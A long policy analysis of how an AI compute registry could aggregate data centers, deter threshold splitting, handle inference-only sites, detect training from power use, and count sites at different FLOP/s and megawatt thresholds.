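In July 2026 EPA issued guidance on "islanded" power plants, which have no connection to the public grid. Parr Brown's *EPA Clarifies Acid Rain Program Applicability for Islanded Power Generation Facilities* explains that EPA was responding to a question about a proposed 500 MW gas plant that would supply only the data center next door. EPA concluded that such a plant is generally exempt from the Acid Rain Program, which limits sulfur dioxide and nitrogen oxide emissions from power plants, but that connecting to the grid later could end the exemption.

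The guidance doesn't address other air programs, so the permitting authority must still decide whether the plant and the data center's generators are one source. They are adjacent, and the plant probably counts as a support facility, so the decision depends on whether they are under common control. If the data center company owns the plant, the two are one source. If an independent power company owns it and sells electricity under an ordinary contract, the Meadowbrook letter suggests they are two sources.

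### Applying the test to buildings A, B and C

Suppose the landlord owns and runs the generators at A and B, and cloud company X runs those at C. A and B are then one source, with 298 tons a year at the default hours. Building C is 3 km (1.9 miles) away, probably too far to be adjacent under the 2019 guidance. Officials who considered function might once have called it adjacent, because the distance is almost the same as in the 1980 pipeline case. Even then, C would be a separate source because X and the landlord are different parties.

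Whether A and B count as one source depends on the lease. If company Y ran the generators at B under its own permit, and the landlord had no power over how Y ran them, A and B would be two sources of 149 tons each.

A registry that copied the test would apply it to accelerators instead of generators. X controls the accelerators in A and C, while Y controls those in B.

| Pair | Adjacent? | Same party controls the generators? | One air source? | Same party controls the chips? | One cluster under the copied test? |
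|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A and B | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| A and C | Probably not | No | No | Yes | No |
| B and C | Probably not | No | No | No | No |

The copied test combines none of the buildings. Each has 5 × 10^19 FLOP/s, so nobody would register at a threshold of 10^20 FLOP/s, even though X has 10^20 FLOP/s across A and C and could use all of it for one model. The test fails because it requires buildings to be both close together and under common control.

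### Which parts suit a registry

Requiring buildings to be close together makes sense for pollution that harms people nearby. Neighbors of A and B breathe exhaust from both, and if B were 50 miles away, its generators would add much less pollution to the air around A. Computing capacity doesn't shrink with distance in this way, since X can train one model across A and C. An AI registry should therefore record each building's location but not require buildings to be adjacent before adding their capacity together.

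A registry that drops adjacency could group sites by function instead. EPA's experience is a warning, since its officials spent decades judging whether one operation was "integral" to another. But a registry can define function more narrowly, by the capacity of the data link between sites or by which sites were used in a given training run. Both are matters of fact, which was rarely true of the relationships EPA had to judge, such as that between a brewery and its landfarm.

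The control test carries over to an AI registry much better, particularly the Meadowbrook letter's principle that only power over the relevant decisions counts. For a registry, the relevant decision is what runs on the chips. The landlord's power over access and cooling wouldn't count. Developer Z, who rents all the chips in B and C, would control them if Z decides what they run.

The Meadowbrook test works poorly when a supplier depends on one customer. Suppose a small cloud company earns nearly all its revenue from Z but keeps the formal right to schedule its own machines. Under the test, Z has influence over the company but not control, so the company's chips wouldn't count toward Z's total. EPA accepted such results partly because it didn't want to hold one company liable for another's violations. That concern is much smaller when the only duty is to report an address and a capacity,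 so a registry could require suppliers to name any customer that uses most of their chips, even one without legal control.

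## How can a rule deal with projects split to stay below the threshold?

If a rule adds up everything a company controls, the company gains nothing by dividing a project among several sites. A rule that counts each site or project separately needs some way to count the parts of a split project together. US law already has several ways to do this, written for air permits, small power plants and mergers.

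### Do thresholds change what companies build?

British solar farms offer the clearest evidence that developers size projects to stay below a threshold. Until the end of 2025, a solar farm in England above 50 MW needed approval from the national government rather than the local council. Solar Energy UK's *Solar industry welcomes English planning reforms* (2024) counted 174 farms built or planned at 49.9 MW, and none proposed between 50 and 99.9 MW. Solar Energy UK is a trade body and had an interest in a higher threshold, but a minister's written answer, the Department for Energy Security and Net Zero's *Infrastructure* (2025), also called projects capped at 49.9 MW a "market distortion". Lord Teverson said in a debate (Hansard, 2025) that he asked about capacity at every solar farm he visited, and the owners would answer 49.5 MW.

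Developers had good reason to stay below 50 MW. According to Frankham X Alpaca Communications' *6 months on* (2026), national approval typically took three to four and a half years, while a successful local application took 12 to 18 months. National approval for a 100 MW farm cost £2 million to £5 million in total. The local planning fee would be about £430,000, excluding the cost of preparing the application. A developer with a 75 MW grid connection might therefore build only 50 MW and leave a third of the connection unused.

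The threshold rose to 100 MW on December 31, 2025. Of seven early projects that Frankham X Alpaca Communications list under the new rule, five are between 98 and 100 MW. The sample is small, and two of the five had started on the national route, but it suggests that the cluster may move to the new threshold.

A threshold doesn't always have this effect. Scotland also sends power stations above 50 MW to a national office, yet Scottish Government figures show that 103 of the 131 applications before that office in the second quarter of 2025 were for 50 to 150 MW. Many developers there were evidently willing to exceed the threshold, though the figures cover all kinds of power station and so aren't directly comparable with the English ones.

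California has a similar pattern among data centers. The California Energy Commission certifies thermal power plants of 50 MW or more, including data centers' backup generators. It can exempt plants between 50 and 100 MW, which then need only local permits. The Union of Concerned Scientists' *Data Centers in California* (2026) found 19 data centers in this range that had applied to the commission. Their peak demand averaged 92 MW. No existing data center in the state used 100 MW or more, which the organization attributes partly to the exemption. Limited land and grid capacity may also contribute, since 12 of the 19 are within a four-square-mile area.

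How capacity is counted also matters in these cases. Great Oaks South, a data center project in San Jose, has 36 standby generators of 3.25 MW each, for a total of 117 MW. The California Energy Commission describes them as unable to generate more than 99.0 MW together. The commission counted another project's 121 MW of generators as 96 MW, and 111 MW at a site in Pittsburg as 92 MW. Data centers normally install spare generators, so the difference isn't evidence of evasion. But all three projects would exceed 100 MW if the commission added up the generators' ratings.

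The British and Californian evidence concerns projects that developers kept small rather than split, but it suggests that companies design projects to stay below a threshold when crossing it costs them millions or takes years. They would have much less reason to do this for a registry that required only an address and a capacity than for NERC registration.

### Small, trimmed and divided projects

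| Case | What the company needs | What it builds | What it files |
|---|---|---|---|
| Honest small project | 40 MW | 40 MW | One 40 MW project |
| Trimmed project | 55 MW | 49 MW, to avoid paperwork | One 49 MW project |
| Sham division | 90 MW | 90 MW on one campus | Two "independent" 45 MW projects |

With a 50 MW threshold, none of these companies would register. Only the third has built something that the rule was meant to cover. Trimming a project is lawful, and the extra 6 MW was never built. If many companies trim their projects, the authority should reconsider the threshold or the burden of registering, as the British government did, instead of accusing the companies of evasion.

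When a rule doesn't make clear how to measure capacity, it is hard to tell whether a developer designed a project to stay below the threshold or misstated its capacity. In a complaint published in the Planning Inspectorate's *General Advice 00312*, someone doubted that a British solar farm with 205,656 panels could have a capacity of only 49 MW. At 300 watts per panel, the total would be about 62 MW. But panels produce direct current, which inverters convert to alternating current for the grid. According to the law firm Pinsent Masons, it was unclear which of the two counted until the government chose the combined alternating-current capacity of the inverters.

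Under that measure, a developer can install extra panels and stay below the threshold. TLT's *High Court considers role of National Policy Statement in ‘overplanted’ solar farm* reports a ruling that extra panels are not in principle contrary to national policy if the developer can justify them. A registry would have the same disputes if it didn't specify which megawatts count or the numerical precision at which peak speed is measured.

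### When are two changes one project?

The three-part source test determines which equipment belongs to one plant. EPA has a separate policy for deciding which changes at an existing plant belong to one project. An increase of 40 tons of nitrogen oxides a year is large enough to bring a project under the strictest permit rules. If a plant adds equipment that emits 30 tons a year and then adds more that emits another 30, neither change reaches 40 tons alone, but the two together do.

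EPA's *Prevention of Significant Deterioration (PSD) and Nonattainment New Source Review (NSR)* (2009) treats changes as one project if they are "substantially related". Changes meet this test if they have an apparent technical or economic connection, or if one would lose much of its benefit without the other. Joint planning, a shared engineering study, closeness in time and connected equipment suggest such a relationship, but none proves it.

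In EPA's example, if a car factory expands its paint line and installs a larger oven to dry the extra cars, the two changes are one project. If the factory also upgrades a boiler to drive a pump elsewhere in the plant, the upgrade is probably a separate project, even though the boiler also heats air for the paint line. EPA rejected the broader idea that changes are related whenever they serve a plant's "overall basic purpose", because almost all investments in a plant would then be related.

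EPA had tried to write a more exact rule. In 2006 it proposed combining changes that depended on each other to be technically or economically viable. Commenters objected that the definitions were too rigid for plants where most processes are at least somewhat connected, and EPA gave up on a bright-line test.

EPA presumes that changes three or more years apart are separate, although evidence of a planned, phased investment can overcome the presumption. It does not presume that changes made at the same time are related, since a large plant may carry out unrelated work in the same month.

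The policy took nine years to come into force. An environmental group challenged it, and EPA suspended it and proposed to revoke it. In *Prevention of Significant Deterioration (PSD) and Nonattainment New Source Review (NNSR)* (2018), EPA decided to keep it. States with approved permit programs may still use their own interpretation.

For data centers, this approach would combine two halls that a company designed together around one substation, but not two halls just because both serve the same cloud business. Buildings A and C would be a borderline case, because each works on its own but the fiber link suggests that X planned them together.

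### One mile and ten miles

FERC uses distance to decide whether power plants count as one site. A 1978 law generally requires utilities to buy power from small renewable plants, with a capacity of up to 80 MW at one site. FERC used to treat plants more than a mile apart as separate sites, and utilities complained that developers were splitting large projects and placing the parts just over a mile apart.

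In 2020, FERC's Order 872 replaced the single distance with three zones. The zones apply only to affiliated plants that use the same energy source, such as two solar farms with the same parent company. The table shows the result for two such farms of 50 MW each.

| Distance between the farms | FERC's rule | Capacity that counts |
|---|---|---|
| One mile or less | Always one site | 100 MW, too large to qualify |
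| More than one mile but less than ten | Presumed separate, but open to challenge | 50 MW each, unless a challenge succeeds |
| Ten miles or more | Always separate | 50 MW each |

FERC measures the distance between the nearest generating equipment at each site. In the middle zone, a utility or another objector can point to shared grid connections, control systems, permits, land leases or financing. It can also show that the same company built both farms within 12 months, but none of these facts is decisive on its own.

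The order limits disputes to cases where distance alone is a poor guide. But the fixed outer limit suits solar farms better than computing. A developer who spreads panels over ten miles needs more land and power lines, while two AI data centers can train a model together from much farther apart.

### Disregarding a structure adopted to avoid a filing

US merger law has a rule against avoidance that is based on a company's purpose. Companies must notify the antitrust authorities before a large merger and then wait, usually for 30 days. Under Rule 801.90, the authorities disregard any device "entered into or employed for the purpose of avoiding the obligation to comply" and apply the law to "the substance of the transaction".

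The rule came up when Toshiba sold its medical-equipment business to Canon for $6.1 billion in March 2016. Toshiba wanted the money before its financial year ended that month, which left no time for the waiting period. A newly created company bought the voting shares for about $900, and Canon paid the full price for a package that included an option to acquire those shares later. The US government alleged that this was a device to avoid the waiting period. In 2019, Canon and Toshiba each agreed to pay $2.5 million to settle.

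A clause like this can cover arrangements that nobody foresaw when the rule was written, but the authority has to show why a company chose a structure, which usually requires internal documents. The Canon case took more than three years to settle. Honest companies also face some uncertainty, because a structure may have both a business purpose and a convenient effect on filing.

### Applying the tools to buildings A, B and C

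| Tool | Certainty for companies | Cost to the authority | Likely errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bright line | High | Low, since a map is often enough | Misses related sites just beyond the line |
| Presumption | Moderate | Moderate, since only contested cases need study | Favors whichever side doesn't have to provide evidence |
| Purpose test | Low for projects near the threshold | High | Misses divisions that have an ordinary business reason |

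Suppose a registry has a threshold of 50 MW or 10^20 FLOP/s and combines only buildings whose chips the same company controls. Building B then stays separate under any of the tools, unless Y is acting for X. The registry must still decide whether A and C, which are 3 km (1.9 miles) apart, count as one project of 90 MW and 10^20 FLOP/s.

A rule can count nearby sites as one project if they are within a fixed distance of each other. If that distance is one mile, a developer can split a project between sites a few miles apart, each below the threshold, and nobody has to register. A ten-mile limit would combine those sites, but the developer could avoid it by choosing a site 11 miles away.

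Under a presumption like FERC's, A and C would count as separate unless the authority showed that they belong together, using evidence such as the fiber link, joint planning documents or a shared construction contract. For a registry, it makes more sense to count X's buildings as one project unless X shows that they are unrelated, because X has the evidence and a wrong decision would only make it register unnecessarily. Under FERC's rule, a wrong decision could take away a developer's right to sell power to the utility.

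Under the purpose test, whether A and C count together depends on why X built C. They do if X had planned 90 MW next to A and moved half of it to avoid registering, but not if X moved it because the utility could supply only 45 MW at the first site. But the two buildings could train the same model in either case, so the reason for the split has little to do with what the registry is for.

A registry should therefore rely mainly on company totals, or on the reversed presumption if it counts by project. A purpose clause is still useful as a backup against projects divided among companies that are independent only on paper. It should carry a penalty, because a company that only has to file late if caught loses nothing by splitting its project.

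### A notification tier below the registration threshold

A lower tier makes splitting less attractive, because the parts of a divided project still appear in a record. The English solar farms at 49.9 MW all needed local planning permission, which is one reason anyone could count them. Air law similarly requires a minor permit for many changes too small for a major one, and EPA uses the dates of those permits to work out whether two changes are less than three years apart.

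For data centers, the lower tier could start at 10 MW of connected load. Full registration at that size would burden many operators for little benefit, but a notice could be a single page with the address, the capacity, the company that controls the chips and its ultimate parent. Buildings A, B and C would each need a notice. The authority would see X's name twice and could add up the capacity itself.

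Some companies might design around the lower threshold as well, but they would have less to gain. Keeping a 90 MW project entirely out of the record would take at least ten sites below 10 MW, each with its own grid connection and cooling. Those sites could train a model together using low-communication methods, but avoiding a one-page form wouldn't justify the expense of building them. The few companies that tried would probably have a more serious reason to stay hidden.

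### Reports from chip sellers and utilities

An operator that doesn't file a notice still has to buy chips and electricity. Koopmanschap and Barten argue that tracking new chips from the factory remains effective even when the sites are small. Only three companies make the high-bandwidth memory that AI chips need, and TSMC dominates advanced packaging.

A registry could use a narrower version of this idea and require sellers to report the buyer's name and the address for any delivery above, say, 500 accelerators. X's purchases for A and C would appear as two deliveries of 20,000 chips to the same buyer. The duty should also cover companies that design chips for their own use, since they may never make a sale. The duty would do little about chips already in circulation, and Koopmanschap and Barten estimate that hundreds of thousands to millions of those have no known owner.

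Utilities could report every new connection of 10 MW or more for computing. If different utilities served A and C, neither would know about the other's building, but the authority would receive both reports. *Detection of dark compute via grid-side power monitoring* (Parshall, 2026) finds that grid load data could reveal many smaller sites that their operators haven't declared.

These reports will sometimes differ from the registry for innocent reasons. A buyer may resell chips, or a developer may reserve more power than it uses. The authority should first ask the company to explain the difference, and investigate only if the explanation doesn't account for it.

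## Should data centers that mostly run finished models be exempt?

Data centers that mostly run finished models probably should not be exempt. Companies can usually switch a large site from running finished models (inference) to training new ones without replacing any chips, and registering takes little work. There is a better case for requiring every large site to register but asking some of them fewer questions.

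### How the two kinds of work differ

Training and inference mostly use the same accelerators, but for inference a company loads many copies of the finished model, and each copy answers its own users. At 8 bits per parameter, a trillion-parameter model takes up 1 terabyte. Five of the 200-gigabyte accelerators in the example could hold it, compared with 80 for training, although the users' text needs extra memory.

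Training a model and running a finished one also place different demands on the network. According to *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025), copies of a model must share their corrections during training but have nothing to exchange when they serve different users. Chips that hold parts of the same copy need fast links in both cases.

Descriptions of how training and inference use power seem to conflict, mostly because they cover different time scales. Maksimov's *Information Is Power*, a June 2026 report for the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, describes training as rapidly fluctuating and inference as lower and more stable. *AI Data Centers Meet Electrical Grids* (2026) compares training to a fairly steady industrial load and describes inference as rising and falling with users' daily and weekly routines. A training site runs near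 its rated power for weeks but swings from one second to the next, while an inference site's power use follows its users' working hours. The second source considers training and inference comparable in the total power they require, so regulators can't distinguish them by a megawatt figure.

### How quickly a site can change over

In May 2026, Anthropic rented all the capacity of Colossus 1, a data center that xAI (now part of SpaceX) had built to train its Grok models. Axios' *Anthropic will get compute capacity from SpaceX* (2026) reports that Anthropic expected access to more than 300 MW and 220,000 Nvidia GPUs "within the month". Anthropic loosened its limits on paying users at the same time, which suggests it wanted at least some of the chips for inference. Even if each GPU were only as fast as an H100 and ran at 40 percent of peak speed, the site could complete a training run of 10^26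 operations in about 13 days.

The site could change back almost as quickly. According to SpaceX's stock-market filing, quoted by Willison (2026), the company can use its computing for its own AI or rent it to others, and either side can end the Anthropic agreements with 90 days' notice. Within a single company, the change requires no contract. If the accelerators already share a fast network, engineers only have to load different software.

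Some inference capacity is harder for a developer to reassign. Amazon, Google and Microsoft offer Anthropic's models to their own cloud customers. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026) estimates that this service used roughly 10 percent of Anthropic's computing in 2025 and notes that a developer may lack the operational control to move such capacity to research. The cloud company that runs the machines could still move it.

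### How AI computing divides

Few companies publish a breakdown, so most figures are estimates.

| Whose computing | Measured by | Training and research | Inference |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, 2025 | Computing | About half | About half |
| Anthropic, 2025 | Spending | $4.1 billion (60%) | $2.7 billion (40%) |
| Rented AI cloud services worldwide, 2026 forecast | Spending | $19.0 billion (45%) | $23.3 billion (55%) |

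The OpenAI estimate comes from Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026), which says research and training had a larger share in 2024. Epoch AI based the Anthropic figures on press reports. The research firm Gartner made the forecast, which also predicts that inference will reach 59 percent in 2027, as reported in 凤凰网's *Gartner预估2026年AI推理支出首次超越模型训练* (2026). The forecast leaves out chips that companies such as Google and Meta own and use themselves. In May, *From Barrier to Bridge* (2026) still estimated that inference used less than half of AI's energy, but it predicts that inference will overtake training. An exemption would therefore cover a growing share of the world's chips.

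Much of the first column didn't go to final training runs, the ones that produce released models. Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, estimate that these runs took 9.6 percent of OpenAI's research and development spending on computing in 2024. The shares were 22.6 percent at MiniMax and 12.3 percent at Z.ai, two smaller Chinese developers. The rest paid for experiments, synthetic data and models that the companies never released. If OpenAI's proportions were similar in 2025, final training runs used about 5 percent of all its computing. A rule that covered only the sites of final training runs could miss most of the places where a company develops its models.

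### What an exemption would save

A company that runs a finished model to answer customers' questions doesn't create a new model. If the registry exists to show where someone could train one, registering that company's data centers may seem unnecessary. Many chip owners are in this position. Epoch AI's median estimates for the five leading developers add up to 6.1 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025, out of about 15.7 million worldwide. The rest were owned or used by companies for more ordinary purposes, such as recommending advertisements.

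Exempting these data centers would avoid little paperwork, though. At most about 155 companies could have met a threshold of 10^20 FLOP/s in late 2025, and each would have filed little more than an address and a capacity.

The case for an exemption is also weaker because of where inference may run in the future. *From Barrier to Bridge* says that operators may spread inference over many sites in different regions, or that large shared datasets may keep it on the same campuses as training. In the first case, many sites would fall below a single-site threshold without an exemption. In the second, the exemption would rarely apply because the same campus would also train models.

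### What it would miss

Suppose cloud company X trains models in building A and serves users from building C, and the two buildings together just reach a registration threshold of "at least 10^20 FLOP/s" across a company's sites. If C is exempt, X's total falls to 5 × 10^19 FLOP/s, and A drops out of the registry too, even though it is used for training.

Exempting data centers that "mostly" run finished models would create another gap. Building C could spend 80 percent of its time serving users and still use the other 20 percent to complete 10^26 operations in 290 days.

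Reinforcement learning makes the boundary between training a model and running one even less clear. Denain and Wu call it "inference-heavy", and in INTELLECT-2 generating answers took about four-fifths of the computing. A site that only generated such answers would be running a model, but its output would be used to train the next version of that model.

Inference can also increase what AI systems can do. A model often solves harder problems if it can reason for longer, and a company with enough chips can run thousands of copies as agents that work together. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* reported in November 2026 that the world's capacity to run agents had grown 4.6 times in a year, while peak computing speed had grown 2.6 times. Each unit of peak speed could therefore run about 1.8 times as many agents as a year earlier. An exemption would leave the fastest-growing kind of capacity unregistered.

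Some of those agents help build new models. According to the same source, OpenAI researchers' spending on coding agents had recently been doubling about every month. An agent that writes training code for the next model is doing inference, but its work is as much a part of AI development as an experiment is.

A registry could measure this capacity directly. Artificial Analysis has a benchmark that counts how many coding agents a system can support per megawatt while meeting targets for speed and delay. The result is useful for buyers, but it depends on the software as well as the chips, so an operator could change it without changing the hardware. Peak speed remains the safer trigger for registration, even though it understates recent growth.

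Opponents of an exemption can also point out that people misuse models by running them. This is a weaker argument for registering buildings, since the authority can't learn what users ask from a building's address. Registration matters more in an emergency. Heim and colleagues suggest that cloud companies could shut down an AI system that spreads like a computer worm. An authority that wanted such help would need to know which companies run large inference sites.

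### Four ways to write an exemption

An exemption could be based on declared use, with the operator stating that a site only runs finished models and promising to report any change. This costs almost nothing, but the authority has to trust the operator, who may not know how the site is used. A cloud company that rents out whole machines would have to ask its customers, and their plans can change within days.

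An exemption could be based on hardware type. Chip makers have begun to sell accelerators designed for inference, such as Nvidia's Rubin CPX, which *Heterogeneous Computing* (2026) cites as part of a trend toward specialization. An inspector could check the chips' model numbers. Most large sites would not qualify, because they use general-purpose accelerators. Those that did qualify could still generate the answers used in reinforcement learning.

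**By network design.** A site is poorly suited to training a large model if its machines can't exchange corrections quickly. Suppose X divides building C into 20 groups of 1,000 accelerators and gives each group a 1 Gbit/s link to everything outside it. Working alone, one group would need more than three years to complete 10^26 operations. If each accelerator generates 1,000 tokens a second, at 4 bytes per token, the group sends about 0.03 Gbit/s of text. Prompts and images would add to that, but a service that handles mainly text could probably stay within the limit.

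This is the most convincing of the four because it restricts what the site can do, but it could still fail. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* warns that advances in distributed training may defeat such limits, and Google's simulated run across eight data centers needed only 0.84 Gbit/s. The groups could also generate answers for reinforcement learning. Sending each group a new copy of a 405-billion-parameter model would take 54 minutes at 8 bits per parameter, so the answers would come from a slightly outdated copy, which the method can tolerate to some extent. Few operators would accept this design just to avoid registering, because it would prevent them from using the building for something else.

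The authority could exempt a site for as long as measurements show that nobody trains models there. Heim and colleagues argue that cloud companies could probably identify large training jobs from billing records and basic technical data, without seeing customers' code. They consider making these methods hard to evade an open problem. A cloud company that also develops models would be classifying its own work, so the authority might prefer to control the measurements.

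### Recognizing training by its power use

In *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power*, Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026) tested whether an electricity meter on a whole facility could reveal a large training run at a site that claimed to do inference.

The method looks for the regular rise and fall in a facility's power demand that training steps produce, about once a second. The frequency drifts as chips overheat or network links become congested, so a test for one fixed frequency soon stops detecting it. The researchers' software divides a five-minute recording into overlapping 16-second pieces, measures the strength of each frequency in each piece, and searches for the strongest sequence of frequencies that changes only gradually from one piece to the next.

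In tests on simulated recordings, with 200 for each setting, the software detected at least 96 percent of training runs when the operator made no attempt to hide them, with a false-alarm rate of 1 percent. With moderate drift, it detected all of them, while the better of the fixed-frequency tests detected 23 percent.

The meter has to take at least two readings a second and average each over no more than half a second. With one reading a second, detection fell to 33 percent, and utilities' billing averages would show nothing.

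A false-alarm rate of 1 percent per recording would mean about three false alarms a day at every site with an honest operator. The researchers therefore combined each day's recordings into one decision, and this method raised 3 false alarms in 2,000 simulated days. They also tested ways an operator might disguise training. The most successful disguise still failed within a day in 87 percent of runs, and in a small experiment it nearly doubled the computing needed for the same result.

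These results are promising, but they come from a simulation. The training part follows published measurements, but the researchers wrote the inference part themselves and haven't checked it against a real facility. The method also detects any regular schedule, so an honest operator who processes documents in large batches could set it off. Equipment that smooths a site's power demand to protect the grid could hide the pattern, and the meter would then have to be closer to the chips. The method doesn't cover training without synchronized steps, and machines that only generate answers for reinforcement learning would presumably look like any other inference.

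Measurements closer to the chips provide more detail. Kimpson and colleagues cite work by Gargiulo and Kulp (2026), who used a probe on a GPU's power cables to separate training from other work with 97 percent accuracy. Rahman and Tajdari (2026) reached 98.2 percent with the chip's own sensors, but only 43 to 87 percent on disguised versions of the hardest workloads.

All of this makes sense for an international agreement that bans certain training runs, but not for a basic registry, where installing a tamper-proof meter would take more work than filling out the one-page form it would spare the operator.

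### What "for training AI" meant in the 2023 order

Executive Order 14110 left unclear whether "for training AI" described a cluster's use or its capability. A company that bought 200,000 H100s to run a chatbot would have had to report them from the start if the phrase meant capability, but only once it trained a model on them if the phrase meant use.

The second reading fits the order better. The threshold was a theoretical maximum, which doesn't depend on the owner's plans, and the duty applied to anyone who acquired a cluster, which happens before the first job runs. A drafter can remove the doubt by writing "capable of training AI, whatever its current use".

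### Registering everyone and asking some for more

A compromise is to count all large sites toward the threshold and vary only what their operators must report. X would register the address, capacity and controlling company of both A and C. It would answer further questions only about A, but would have to notify the authority before using C for training. If X lied about how it used C, the authority would still know that the site exists and how large it is.

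Maksimov proposes a broader version for electricity. Congress would direct the Energy Information Administration to require standardized reports from data centers, with separate figures for training and inference, and for IT equipment, cooling and power delivery. The reports would mainly be meant to help grid operators plan for sudden changes in demand and researchers find ways to save energy. Operators have voluntarily disclosed little of this information. Maksimov cites a 2024 study of 13 major operators in which only Google had published the electricity use of its AI hardware.

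Separate figures for training and inference would also help an AI registry, since a site that reported no training one year and 30 percent the next would stand out. But annual figures would arrive too late to give warning, because building C could start and finish a run of 10^26 operations within 58 days. The registry would also need clearer definitions. Maksimov describes training as developing and fine-tuning models, and inference as generating output in response to users' prompts. Generating answers for reinforcement learning is training by purpose, although the chips are doing inference. An AI registry should count this work as training, along with experiments and generating synthetic data for new models. Otherwise a developer could truthfully report that a site runs almost entirely inference while using it mainly to build the next model.

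## How many existing data centers would each threshold catch?

At least 24 data centers had a peak speed above 10^20 FLOP/s at 16-bit precision in June 2026. Nobody seems to have a reliable count for lower speed thresholds. For megawatt thresholds, published estimates give the share of data center load a rule would cover, but not the number of sites.

### Estimates for each threshold

The counts for computing speed come from Epoch AI's list of large AI data centers as of June 11, 2026. Twenty-five sites had more than 101,000 H100-equivalents, the number needed for 10^20 FLOP/s at 16 bits. One was Alibaba's site in Zhangbei, China, which Epoch AI then estimated at 130,000. By September, Epoch AI had cut that estimate to about 32,000, according to Globaïa's copy of the data. With the lower estimate, 24 of the sites are above the threshold.

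Calculating shares also requires a world total. *Largest AI Data Center*, an Epoch AI analysis from June, gives 20.2 million H100-equivalents for the end of March. Only 14 of the 24 sites had passed 10^20 by then, and together they held about 3.9 million H100-equivalents.

NERC calculated the shares for 50 and 75 MW, and Brinckman presented them in August. Uptime Institute's *Draft grid rules position data centers as active grid participants* (2026) gives the share for 20 MW but doesn't state who estimated it or how. Cells are empty where no estimate seems to exist.

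| Threshold | Sites caught | Share of capacity caught |
|---|---|---|
| 10^18 FLOP/s | | |
| 10^19 FLOP/s | At least 39 (Epoch AI, June 2026) | At least 26% of the world's AI computing (*Largest AI Data Center*, March 2026) |
| 10^20 FLOP/s | At least 24 (Epoch AI, June 2026) | At least 19% of the world's AI computing (calculated from Epoch AI, March 2026) |
| 20 MW | | About 95% of "grid-powered data centers" (Uptime Institute, July 2026) |
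| 50 MW | | 86% of data center load expected by the end of 2027 (Brinckman, August 2026) |
| 75 MW | | 80% of the same load (Brinckman, August 2026) |
| 100 MW | | |

The speed figures are minimums, because sites that Epoch AI hasn't found may also exceed the thresholds. The count of 39 for 10^19 FLOP/s is probably far too low. A site needs only about 10 MW to reach that speed, while Epoch AI looks mainly for sites that will reach about 100 MW, according to its *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026).

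The count for 10^20 should be more accurate, though it could still miss many sites. In September, Epoch AI's list covered 13.9 million H100-equivalents, an estimated 44 percent of the world total. The remaining 17.7 million or so could fill at most 175 more sites at the 10^20 threshold, and only if smaller sites held none of them.

A site with 10^18 FLOP/s draws about 1 MW. Using a 2023 estimate by Pilz and Heim, Koopmanschap and Barten estimate that somewhere between 1,325 and 30,000 data centers worldwide are that large, including data centers that do no AI work.

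### Gaps in the datasets

Epoch AI's coverage of the world's AI computing has grown quickly. *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub* covered 13 sites in November 2025, with about 15 percent of the total. The share was 26 percent in March 2026, and Epoch AI's *AI data centers* reports 44 percent across 86 sites in September. Epoch AI's *Methodology* estimates 46 percent on December 3, with a 90 percent confidence interval of 30 to 79 percent.

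The 15 percent that Koopmanschap and Barten cite is therefore out of date. Their world total of 20.2 million also appears to be in H100-equivalents, not individual chips. Epoch AI could trace 78 percent of that total to an owner, but even its newer figure for the share of computing it has located is much lower, at 46 percent.

The remaining gaps are systematic. Most of the listed sites are in the United States, and Globaia's *The Build-out* notes that only three of the 86 sites in September were Chinese. Epoch AI leaves out most data centers that opened before 2024. It also has trouble with Amazon's standard buildings, which can hold tens of thousands of chips without obvious outdoor cooling equipment.

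An older Epoch AI dataset covers smaller clusters. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025), by Pilz and colleagues, used it to study more than 500 systems and found that the United States had about three-quarters of their total performance and China 15 percent. But the dataset included only 10 to 20 percent of the world's capacity in March 2025. Epoch AI's *GPU Clusters Documentation* estimates that the dataset covered 20 to 37 percent of H100s and 12 percent of A100s.

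Counting the entries in that dataset wouldn't give the number of existing sites, because a cluster gets a second entry after a major upgrade and some entries are for planned systems. Epoch AI also hid the names of Chinese clusters and rounded their figures to one significant digit, partly to keep owners from removing the public information it relies on. It has since stopped maintaining the dataset.

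Commercial lists cover more ordinary data centers, but they often count planned sites. Uptime Institute's *Giant data center power plans reach extreme levels* (2026) identified more than 350 campuses above 100 MW announced since early 2021. The institute's *Giant data centers 1H26* (2026) counted 84 new proposals in the first half of 2026. Neither figure is a count of operating campuses.

### How much the conversions change the count

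Epoch AI rates chips at 8 bits because it believes most frontier training runs use that precision. At 8 bits, a site needs only about 50,500 H100-equivalents to reach 10^20 FLOP/s, and the June count rises from 24 to 33.

Errors in the estimates have a similar effect. Epoch AI often estimates a site's IT load from the cooling equipment in satellite images, then infers the chips from that load and the owner's recent purchases. It expects 80 percent of its IT load estimates to be within a factor of 1.4 of the true value. In the June list, only 19 sites would exceed 10^20 at 16 bits if every estimate were 1.4 times too high, and 29 would if every estimate were 1.4 times too low. Real errors would partly cancel out, so the effect on the total should be smaller.

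The type of chip can matter more than either. The September data list Nvidia's relatively slow H20s at Zhangbei. That site has an IT load of 169 MW but about the same computing speed as a 28 MW CoreWeave site in Dalton, Georgia.

This makes it hard to convert a speed threshold into megawatts. The next table shows how much power a site needs for 10^20 FLOP/s under different assumptions.

| Basis for the conversion | Power for 10^20 FLOP/s |
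|---|---|
| van Berkel's round figure for a 1 GW site | 10 MW |
| van Berkel's figure for a single rack | 24 MW |
| Average of Epoch AI's 86 sites, at 8 bits | 48 MW |
| Accelerators in buildings A, B and C, at 16 bits | 72 MW |
| Average of Epoch AI's 86 sites, at 16 bits | 96 MW |

A drafter could find support for any figure from 10 to 96 MW. Pilz and Heim estimated that 335 to 1,325 data centers of all kinds exceeded 10 MW in 2023, and a 96 MW threshold would catch far fewer. For a threshold defined at 16-bit precision, the 16-bit average is the best of these conversions because it reflects the chips that companies have installed.

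The count also depends on whether the rule measures IT load or total site load. CoreWeave's site in Norway has an IT load of 42 MW, Microsoft's SAT14 in San Antonio has 47 MW, and Firmus's site in Melbourne has 41 MW. Epoch AI normally estimates site load by multiplying IT load by 1.2 for the biggest cloud companies and by 1.4 for others, which gives 59, 56 and 57 MW for these sites. A 50 MW threshold would catch all three if it applied to site load, but none if it applied to IT load.

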